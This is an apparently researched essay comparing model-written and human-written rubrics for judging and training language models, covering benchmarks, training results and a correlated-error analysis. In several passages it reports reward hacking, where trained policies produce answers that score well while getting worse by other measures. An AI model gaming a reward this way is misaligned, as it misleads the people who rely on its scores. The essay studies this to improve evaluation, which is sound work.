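One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format, and wanted it to handle every case. No short program can do that, so the human rubric required the answer to say so, state which queries it supported and implement those. The model's rubric required the code to handle "all the cases". It also required a particular code library and programming pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned.

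One of the two answers claimed to handle everything but covered only some queries. The other explained the problem and offered a limited converter. The human rubric favoured this more honest answer, but the model's rubric favoured the first one.

Another user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user gave no interest rate, and a deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year but to about 519,000 at 5%. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

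The human rubric is debatable here, because it also penalised any calculation based on a guessed rate. Some users would probably prefer an answer that gave an example at 3%, labelled as an assumption, and asked for the real figure. But a rubric that fails an answer for asking for the rate is clearly worse. If a developer used many such rubrics in training, the policy would learn to guess when it should ask.

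The same habit is more serious when a request is harmful. In one safety example, a user wanted a graphic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric required vivid details of the neck and feet. Across the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, judges picked the preferred answer in only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs when using model-written rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% when using human rubrics. With only about 80 safety pairs, small differences between methods mean little, but this gap is far too large to be chance.

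The prompt may be part of the problem. The OpenRubric prompt in the paper tells the model to write a checklist for judging whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". A model that follows this instruction will turn an impossible or harmful demand into a criterion. The prompt mentions implicit requirements, but it doesn't tell the model to consider whether the request makes sense or whether the right response is to refuse. The baseline prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does ask the model to outline a strong answer and list likely failures first. But all five methods did badly on safety, so the wording of one prompt can't be the whole explanation.

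### How representative is RubricBench?

DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 40% without a rubric, worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which length, formatting or tone favours the worse answer, and these features are known to sway model judges, so the scores don't show that the two models usually prefer worse answers. On more ordinary pairs, such as those in Zhou and Tan's small test, judges with model-written checklists did much better.

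The gap of 22 to 28 points was therefore measured on unusually hard cases, and the average gap across everyday requests is probably smaller. These hard cases still matter for training, because a policy rewarded for answers that look good will produce more and more answers that look better than they are, and a rubric has to distinguish them from good ones.

The unmatched share needs to be interpreted even more cautiously, because the senior reviewer removed criteria that the two annotators didn't agree on. A model's criterion could therefore count as a hallucination even if one annotator had also thought of it.

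Length also inflates the share of criteria with no human match. OpenRubric's lists have about 15 criteria, while a typical human rubric has about 5. Even if the model covered all five human criteria once each, the other ten would have no match, and the unmatched share would be 67%, not far below OpenRubric's 72.6%. Length can't explain RocketEval's result, because its lists are about as short as the human ones and more than half of their criteria still match no human criterion.

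Another measurement in the same paper suggests that most unmatched criteria are at least relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary 732 model-written criteria and 574 human ones were on a scale from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning irrelevant or made up. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. This evidence is limited because the rater was itself a model.

### When extra criteria do harm

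A relevant criterion can still make a rubric worse. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for the correct answer and two for style, so a wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while a correct answer that meets neither scores 1/3.

Weights can prevent this. With a weight of 5 for correctness and 1 for each of the two style criteria, the correct answer would score 5/7 and the wrong one 2/7. But the rubric writer has to know which criterion is essential, and the SQL example shows that models can get this wrong.

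Harmful criteria can also be hard to spot. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two models which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the better rubric 40% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only 15%. When the models instead compared answers written to satisfy each rubric, their accuracy rose to 91% and 76%. So asking a model to read a rubric and remove the bad criteria may not work well.

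### Does meeting one list satisfy the other?

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics by editing answers. Three models wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations from the questions alone. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then edited each answer just enough to meet every criterion on a model-written rubric. If that rubric had the same requirements as the physicians' rubric, the edited answer should have scored higher on both.

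Edits that satisfied Claude Opus 5's rubrics fixed, on balance, only 11% of the answers' original failures on the physicians' criteria. For rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Making the answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail the model-written criteria, they no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. This is probably because both lists include the basics, which a strong model already covers. Making an answer worse removes those basics, which lowers both scores. Improving it means meeting the remaining criteria on one list, which overlap much less with those on the other.

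This is a problem for training a strong policy, which can learn only from criteria that some of its answers fail. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to meet one failed criterion at a time. For 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria, the edited answer met no additional criteria on the physicians' list.

Editing answers to meet all of the physicians' criteria hardly raised the answers' scores on the model-written rubrics either. The experiment shows that the two lists differ beyond the basics, but not which one a patient should prefer.

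### Rubrics that software maintainers accepted

The result is much more favourable for software documentation. In *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), AI agents update the user guides of open source projects after a change to the code or a report that something is missing. Models write the rubrics for grading these updates, but only after a lot of preparation.

First, a research agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol studies the change and the project's files. It can search the internet and install and try the software. It reports what readers need to know, and a model turns the report into criteria. The rubric writer then compares several sample updates to find differences that the draft rubric doesn't cover, and checks whether each difference matters to readers. Finally, a model from another family audits the rubric. Any disputed criterion needs specific evidence, such as a line of code or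 a test, and the two models exchange arguments until the auditor accepts the rubric or they reach a limit.

In one debate, both models agreed that a program accepted web addresses as input but disagreed about how important it was for the guide to say so. The author pointed out that most of the sample updates mentioned it. The auditor replied that the original request and the tests were about local files, and the author lowered the criterion's priority. RubricBench found that models struggle to tell which requirements matter, and this kind of argument directly addresses that weakness.

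Liu and colleagues compared the finished rubrics with criteria from project maintainers who hadn't seen the rubrics. For 23 documentation updates, the generated rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria (90.9%), missed 17 and conflicted with 5. Of the 361 generated criteria, 59.8% matched one of the maintainers' criteria.

Of the 137 generated criteria that were absent from those lists, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting conventions. In a small, informal follow-up, the maintainers read the generated rubrics and often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of.

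The two kinds of rubric also ranked the sample updates similarly, agreeing on 85.0% of the comparisons between updates for the same task. If there were no ties, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.70. For the clinical notes in Shah and colleagues' study, tau between clinicians' rubrics and o3's was 0.34 to 0.46. The documentation updates came from different agents and may have varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank.

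The DoGBench comparison may make the generated rubrics look better than they are. The maintainers commented on sample updates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the comments into draft criteria, and the maintainers edited and approved those. This probably made the two lists more alike in form. The rubric writer had also studied sample updates, so it and the maintainers may have been reacting to the same mistakes. Two DoGBench authors are also affiliated with Promptless, which builds documentation agents.

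Experts also gave good marks to the rubrics in *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026), which grades agents that browse websites or use software tools. Five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks from 1 to 5:

| Rubric | Relevance | Little overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Template for the field, written by hand | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Generated by a model | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
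| Designed by experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The generated rubrics came close to the experts' own, but their broad headings are easier to get right than the detailed criteria a single request needs. Ding generates one rubric for each type of task and reuses it, typically with five headings such as "error recovery". The model's rubrics were weakest on unusual situations. Unlike the experts' rubrics, they sometimes left out what an agent should do when a website shows a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots.

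### Why the results differ so much

RubricBench and DoGBench differ in almost every respect:

| | RubricBench | DoGBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly chat, coding and reasoning | Updating software documentation |
| What the rubric writer sees | The request | The project's files, the internet and sample updates |
| Source of the human criteria | Two annotators, from the request alone | One maintainer, from comments on sample updates |
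| Criteria per human rubric | Mostly 4–6 | 10.5 on average |
| Criteria per generated rubric | 4.4–15.4, depending on the method | 15.7 on average |
| What counts as a match | The same constraint with the same scope | Partial matches can count |
| Recall | 26–54% | 90.9% |
| Unmatched share | 54–76% | 40.2% |

The matching rule could account for much of the gap. In RubricBench, two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. If the human rubric requires the boiler email to offer times for a plumber's visit, a model's criterion that the email "gives the landlord the information needed to arrange a repair" doesn't match, because it is broader. Other studies use looser rules. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), for instance, counts a criterion as missed only if nothing in the generated rubric is similar enough to it.

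Skalnes and colleagues scored the same generated HealthBench rubrics under two matching rules. F1 was about 0.5 when a model rated the similarity between criteria on a scale from 0 to 9, but fell to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. Still, a loose rule can't be the only reason for DoGBench's good result, because the agreement on rankings doesn't depend on matching criteria.

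The type of task probably matters too. A documentation update has to describe what the software does, and a model can find that out from the code. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) reports similarly high recall for another task with plenty of documents, checking a company's contracts and records before a business deal. One expert criterion requires the summary to give a contract's total value of $43.2 million, which the rubric writer can look up. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered about 78% of the expert criteria in a single attempt, without elaborate research. The same model judged which criteria matched, and no person checked its judgments, so the true figure could be lower.

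Having the model do research before it writes the rubric seems to help further. Karkehabadi and colleagues had the model search the documents in several ways, such as going through each contractual obligation or following one company's name from file to file, and recall rose to about 87%. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. Similarly, in RubricBench, sampling more rubrics from the same request did not help.

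Reaching this recall took 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, far too many for a usable rubric. When the researchers ranked the candidates automatically and kept the top 60, recall dropped to 35%, although someone who knew the expert's rubric could have picked 60 that preserved the 87%. The ranking method was crude. It favoured criteria that resembled many others, so it tended to pick near-duplicates. But two attempts to have a language model prune the list made the overall match with the experts' rubrics worse. On these tasks, the model was much better at generating the experts' criteria than at picking them out of a long list.

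The final test had only four tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change. Liu and colleagues also did not report how well their rubrics would match the maintainers' criteria without the research or the debate. Running DoGBench's procedure on RubricBench's requests, with the same matching rule, would help separate these explanations.

More research might not have fixed the savings question, though, because no document contains the user's interest rate. The mistake was to assume that the question could be answered without it. DoGBench handles a similar problem in a separate step before grading, in which a model decides whether a change needs new documentation. The model agreed with the maintainers in 41 of 42 cases. A rubric writer could likewise decide whether a request is possible, safe and complete enough to answer before listing what a good answer should contain.

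## Which kind of rubric trains the better model?

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of rubric is to train the same policy on each. Gunjal and colleagues did this with HealthBench and its physician-written rubrics. They set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the others:

| What the policy learned from | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubrics made from reference answers | 35.9 |
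| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics made from the question alone | 32.0 |
| A mark from 1 to 10 for how the answer compares with the reference | 31.7 |
| A mark from 1 to 10 with no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Imitating the experts' answers, with no reward | 20.4 |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single mark. Every policy was then graded on the test conversations using the physicians' rubrics. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 1.1 points lower than the one trained on model-written rubrics with references, even though the test should have favoured it because its training criteria came from the same project as the test criteria and followed the same conventions.

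Training the model to imitate the experts' answers worked worst of all. The answers were apparently far more useful as a source of rubric criteria than as text to copy.

Rubrics also beat a plain mark on other data. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on their own medical and science questions, their best rubric method beat the plain mark by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

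### Is the 1.1-point difference real?

The table has no error bars, so readers have to estimate the role of chance themselves. One source of chance is the choice of test conversations. If the gap between the two policies' scores varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap is 25 / √1000, or about 0.8 points. A gap of 1.1 points could then easily be due to chance.

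Scores can also vary between training runs. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues again trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that o3-mini had written from reference answers. This set-up appears to match the top row of the table, but the model scored 37.2% instead of the 35.9% reported there. The two runs may have differed in some detail, such as how the judge combined the criteria. Still, the 1.3-point difference between them is larger than the 1.1-point difference between physician-written and model-written rubrics. Repeating each run would help. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this, averaging its HealthBench training results over five random seeds.

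So the top two rows are best read as a tie, though the model-written rubrics also depended on clinicians, who had vetted the reference answers.

The prompt-only rubrics are a better test of how well a model can write rubrics unaided, and training with them produced a score only 2.8 points lower than training with the physicians' rubrics. Replacing the plain mark with physicians' rubrics raised the score by 10.9 points, compared with 8.1 for prompt-only rubrics, or about three-quarters of the gain.

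The size of the loss also depends on the writer. Gunjal and colleagues trained further policies on prompt-only rubrics from six models:

| Rubric writer, without references | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | 32.4 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1 |

With GPT-4o as the writer, the gap to the physicians' rubrics shrinks to 0.6 points. The paper concludes that more capable models generally write more useful rubrics, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion-parameter one, so much of this ranking may be noise. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised its score by 3.5 points, more than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst writers in the table, so access to the reference answers mattered more for these models than the choice of writer. All six models are now old, and a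 current one might need the reference answers less.

A tie between the two kinds of rubric with a 7-billion-parameter policy may also not hold for a stronger one. A weak policy gets many basics wrong and can learn them from either kind, but a strong one has to learn from criteria beyond the basics, where Skalnes and colleagues found little overlap between the two kinds.

### Breadth, labels and pitfalls

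The experiment that produced the 37.2% also tested which parts of a model-written rubric matter. Gunjal and colleagues removed one element at a time:

| Rubric used in training | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 37.2 |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2 |
| Without the labels Essential, Important and so on | 38.8 |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9 |

Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, so the less important criteria seem to help train the policy. Removing the model's importance labels raised the score by 1.6 points. That is close to the difference between the two runs that were meant to be identical, so the gain may be noise, but the labels at least didn't help.

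Removing the pitfalls made no difference, which fits the researchers' suspicion that models write weak ones. Negative criteria may still be useful, though. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on HealthBench with training on a custom set of rubrics. In HealthBench, 22.5% of criteria require something to be absent, compared with 8.6% in the custom set. Policies trained on HealthBench showed milder forms of reward hacking. The paper links this to the larger share of negative criteria, but the two sets of rubrics probably differ in other ways too.

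### A comparison that human writers won

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics. They used two sets of prompts with such rubrics. One has 1,500 training prompts, all everyday requests, with about 10 criteria each. The other has 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and maths, with about 18 expert-written criteria each. For the same prompts, o3-mini wrote rubrics from the question alone. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of rubric with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

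In the table below, the first five rows show the policies trained on everyday requests and the last four show those trained on the expert problems. The last column shows results for human rubrics with new criteria added during training.

| Test | Before training | o3-mini's mark from 1 to 10 | o3-mini's rubrics | Human rubrics | Human rubrics plus added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
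| Everyday requests, win rate | 39.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| Expert problems, rubric score | 33.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Expert problems, win rate | 31.9 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
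| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Human rubrics beat rubrics written by o3-mini on seven of the nine measures. They led by 2.2 and 2.1 points on the two rubric scores, which is similar to the 2.8-point lead of physicians' rubrics over prompt-only rubrics in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues.

The rubric scores favour the human rubrics, since people following the same rules wrote the test criteria. The win rates avoid this problem because Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the trained model's answer with the starting model's without a rubric. The trained model's answer won only if Gemini chose it in both orders. Human rubrics led by 9.4 points in win rate on everyday requests. With 487 test questions, that lead is about three standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The 5.4-point lead on 332 expert problems is less certain. The standard errors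 don't account for differences between training runs in either case.

Answer length may explain part of the advantage of human rubrics. On AlpacaEval, they led by 6.9 points, but the lead disappeared once the score was corrected for length. The policy trained on human rubrics probably wrote longer answers, which model judges tend to score higher.

o3-mini's rubrics also barely beat o3-mini's own plain marks, and on AlpacaEval they did worse. In the HealthBench experiment, prompt-only rubrics had beaten the plain mark by 8.1 points. The choice of judge may explain this. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both rewards, so the rubric gave a weaker judge the benefit of o3-mini's knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues had o3-mini give the plain marks, and its own rubrics could tell it little that it didn't already know.

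Another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They trained policies with four judges, and rubrics helped most with the smallest. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, rubrics added less than a point. GPT-4o-mini fits the pattern less well, since rubrics added 2.6 points when it was the judge.

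### Adding criteria during training

The last column of the table shows Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics method, which addresses a weakness of human rubrics. These rubrics mostly describe what a good answer contains, and their writers can't foresee everything a policy will start to do.

One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this gets full marks, even if it adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. The rubric gives no points for noting that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

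At each training step, the current policy and an earlier version both answer the question. o3-mini compares eight pairs of their answers, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to watch for answers that exploit the rubric and to base every new criterion on something in the answers. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The judge uses these alongside the human ones.

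This raised the rubric scores by another 2.2 and 2.3 points, about as much as the earlier gain from using human rubrics instead of o3-mini's. The human rubrics had evidently left out things that a model could add when given the policy's answers. The same model had written weaker rubrics when given only the question.

Comparing answers in pairs was important. When o3-mini saw one answer at a time, the added criteria still improved the rubric scores, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 33.6%, below the 36.2% from human rubrics alone. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric lowered the score on everyday requests from 61.0 to 59.4. Rezaei and colleagues report no run that added criteria to model-written rubrics, so it is unclear whether doing so would have closed the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics.

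### How much harm can a missing criterion do?

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for filling the gaps in a rubric. They assume that an answer's true reward U is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, while the rubric's reward R covers only some of them. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that the expected reward rises. Their Proposition 1 limits how far the rubric's gradient g_R can be from the true gradient g_U:

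‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × ‖w_I‖₁

Here ∇ log π measures how an answer's log-probability changes with the parameters, so the first factor depends on the policy and not on the missing criteria. The second factor, ‖w_I‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the missing criteria's weights.

The difference between the gradients is the average of ∇ log π × (U − R) over the policy's answers. Since ∇ log π averages to zero, subtracting a constant from U − R doesn't change this average, so only the variation in U − R between answers matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference is at most the root-mean-square norm of ∇ log π times the standard deviation of U − R. U − R is the points an answer would have earned on the missing criteria, so its standard deviation cannot exceed their total weight.

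Suppose the rubric for the email about the broken boiler omits the criterion about offering times for a plumber, which has a weight of 3. The proposition uses the full 3, but the standard deviation is 1.5 if half the emails offer times, 0.9 if nine in ten do, and 0 if they all do, in which case the omission doesn't affect training. The standard deviation is never more than half the total weight, so the limit is always at least twice as high as it needs to be.

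A rubric can therefore miss many of an expert's criteria and still give nearly the right gradient, as long as the policy's answers rarely differ on the missing ones. The proposition doesn't cover rubrics with wrong criteria, because it assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs on the complete list. By the same reasoning, each wrong criterion would add its weight to the possible error. The proposition also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

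### Newer experiments with physicians

Three medical experiments from 2026 also trained policies on both model-written criteria and criteria that physicians had written or revised.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, and had three physicians choose the better answer. GPT-5.1 saw both answers and the majority's choice and drafted a rubric. A physician then marked mistakes, unclear criteria and omissions, and a second physician had to approve the result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct once on the drafts and once on the revised rubrics:

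| Test | Before training | GPT-5.1's drafts | Revised by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

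Training with the revised rubrics gave better results on six of the seven measures. The drafts alone produced most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, but none of the improvement in medical reasoning. The drafts did better on safety and ethics, perhaps because the prompt told GPT-5.1 to focus on safety. The physicians contributed more than the table shows, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer they had preferred before it wrote its drafts.

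*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' HealthBench rubrics with prompt-only rubrics from GPT-4.1 and with 29 reusable criteria distilled from the physicians' rubrics. The reusable criteria trained better policies than GPT-4.1's rubrics and were competitive with the physicians' originals. These results suggest that physicians' rubrics beat prompt-only ones here as well. However, the reusable criteria also appeared in the policy's prompt during training, which gave them an advantage over GPT-4.1's rubrics.

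The exception is *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained the rubric writer together with the policy, both versions of Qwen3-4B. In one variant, the writer never saw a physician's rubric. It was rewarded when its rubrics distinguished between the policy's answers, when its criteria differed from each other, and when the policy could use a rubric to revise an answer and score higher on that rubric.

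| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Trained writer, no physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |
| Trained writer, guided by physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

On HealthBench Hard, training on rubrics from a language model that had never seen a physician's rubric led to a score 6.2 points higher than training on physicians' rubrics, even though the test was graded on physicians' criteria. The two setups also differed in ways other than who wrote the rubrics. The physicians' rubrics stayed fixed, while the model's changed as the policy improved. With model-written rubrics, each answer's reward was also averaged over several rubrics, which reduces noise and makes ties less likely. Ding and colleagues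 ran each experiment only once and used the same judge for training and testing.

Training with either the physicians' rubrics or the unguided writer's rubrics also lowered the policy's other scores in the table. One of these was on RaR-Medicine, another medical test, which uses rubrics of the kind Gunjal and colleagues generated, so the gain on HealthBench Hard didn't extend even to other medical questions. Only the writer guided by physicians' rubrics improved all four scores.

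### Do people notice the improvement?

In all these experiments, a language model graded the trained policies. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* is one of the few projects that had people evaluate the trained policy. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, with rewards based on rubrics drawn from scientific papers. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans during training.

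The researchers recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training. Three experts assessed each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the earlier plan twice. The average mark rose from 7.31 out of 10 before training to 7.89 after.

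The improvement was uneven. The share of comparisons in which experts preferred the trained model's plan was:

| Question | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Does the plan meet the requirements? | 77.1 |
| Would it lead to better results? | 73.4 |
| Is it sound? | 72.5 |
| Is it clear how to carry it out? | 43.7 |
| Is it feasible and free of needless complexity? | 36.4 |

Rewarding plans for meeting more criteria seems to have made them do more, including unnecessary things. The judge was supposed to check whether plans were efficient, and its efficiency scores rose during training, but a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated the plans as less efficient over time. After about 120 training steps, the judge's overall scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. The researchers used the version of the model from step 100.

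The experts considered 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan, so a model with access to the paper wrote mostly sensible criteria. The study provides good evidence that training on model-written rubrics can lead to improvements that experts recognise. But it did not train a policy on expert-written rubrics, so it does not show whether those would have led to larger improvements.

It also gives a reason to be careful with the other results. When three leading models compared the same plans, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa = 0.297). Model graders may still get the average right over hundreds of plans, as they did here, but a gap of one or two points between two policies may be too small for them to detect reliably.

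### Why a large gap between rubrics can become a small gap between models

On RubricBench's pairs, human rubrics beat model-written ones by 22 to 28 points. Models trained with the two kinds of rubric usually differed by 1 to 4 points on rubric-graded tests, and sometimes the model-written rubrics did better. The first figure measures correct choices between two answers and the second measures points on a rubric, but the different units can't fully explain so large a contrast.

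Averaging partly explains how a less accurate rubric can train a nearly equal model. Suppose a policy writes two answers to each of 3,500 questions. A rubric that favours the better answer 58% of the time pushes the policy the right way 2,030 times and the wrong way 1,470 times, a surplus of 560. A rubric that is right 85% of the time has a surplus of 2,450. If the mistakes are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and even the surplus of 560 is far more than the 60 or so that chance would typically produce. The policy then improves about four times more slowly with the weaker rubric, but with enough training the two policies may end up close together.

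Mistakes in the same direction don't cancel out, so more training will only strengthen a bad habit such as guessing a missing interest rate. An average score over 1,000 conversations can hide the habit if it matters in only a few of them.

The answers in training are also easier to tell apart than RubricBench's deliberately difficult pairs. When a small model answers the same question 16 times, many of the answers will differ in more obvious ways, such as whether they mention a symptom that needs urgent care.

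Reference answers also help. The rubric writers in RubricBench saw only the request, while the models whose rubrics tied with the physicians' worked from clinician-approved answers. Without those answers, human rubrics had a small but fairly consistent lead, and Ding and colleagues found an exception only after training the writer. Their unguided writer is also the most striking case of the mismatch between the two measures. Its rubrics picked the preferred answer in just 51.0% of RubricBench's pairs, barely better than chance, yet they trained the better policy on HealthBench Hard. The writer was rewarded for rubrics that separated this particular policy's answers to medical questions, which is a different task from judging RubricBench's mix of chat, code and science.

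The remaining possibility is that the trained models differ in ways the test can't detect. When Farrow and colleagues inserted a serious error into an answer, its score under physicians' rubrics often stayed the same, so a policy that learned to make such errors might lose few points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case where the usual score was misleading. The researchers trained medical policies on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and held back the physicians' consensus criteria for testing. The consensus criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in the text. When the reward was a weighted sum of separate verdicts, the score on the conversation-specific criteria rose, but the score on the consensus criteria fell below that of the untrained model.

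This would have looked like progress on the conversation-specific score alone. Physicians might have noticed the decline if they had compared the answers without knowing which policy produced them, but none of the medical experiments described here tested this.

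## Do the rubric writer, the judge and the trained model make the same mistakes?

Unrelated mistakes in a reward largely cancel out over many questions, but mistakes in the same direction add up. For example, a reward that favours the worse answer in 300 of 1,000 pairs is right 70% of the time. But if all 300 pairs concern the dose of one drug, the policy learns the wrong dose.

A blind spot that the rubric writer and the judge share can produce mistakes of this kind. If the writer doesn't think of a flaw, the rubric has no criterion for it. A judge that gives one mark for the whole answer may still notice the flaw and lower the mark, but a judge that only answers yes or no to each criterion can't penalize it unless some criterion is broad enough to cover it, such as "the advice is safe".

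If the writer and the judge each miss a flaw with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). With p = 0.3:

| Correlation | Both miss the flaw | Judge misses a flaw that the writer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

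When the rubric writer's misses and the judge's misses have a correlation of 0.5, both models miss the same flaw more than twice as often as they would if their misses were unrelated. The judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but most of its errors are on flaws that the rubric also misses.

If the rubric writer and the judge both miss a flaw, the flaw itself doesn't affect the reward, but training still makes it more common if it tends to come with something the reward favours, such as a more detailed treatment plan. If the rubric writer turns a misconception into a criterion, training rewards it directly. The trained model can share the misconception too. If all its answers to a question contain the same error, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce, even with a perfect rubric and judge.

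### How closely related are the models?

Developers often use models from the same family for at least two of the three roles of rubric writer, judge and trained model. The table shows this for the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues (first row), the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues (next two rows) and the model-written rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues (last row).

| Experiment | Rubric writer | Judge | Policy |
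|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists for WildChat requests | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Medical questions with reference answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Science questions with reference answers | o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Everyday requests and expert problems | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both during training and when they tested the trained policies on HealthBench. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, which made the test more independent, but GPT-4o-mini could easily miss an error in the test that it had also missed during training.

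The comparison of six rubric writers used three OpenAI models and three Qwen models, with the same OpenAI judge throughout. Policies trained on the OpenAI models' rubrics averaged 33.1%, against 31.9% for the Qwen models' rubrics. The OpenAI writers may have suited the judge better, or they may have been more capable. Adding a Qwen judge would have helped separate these explanations.

### A made-up word becomes a requirement

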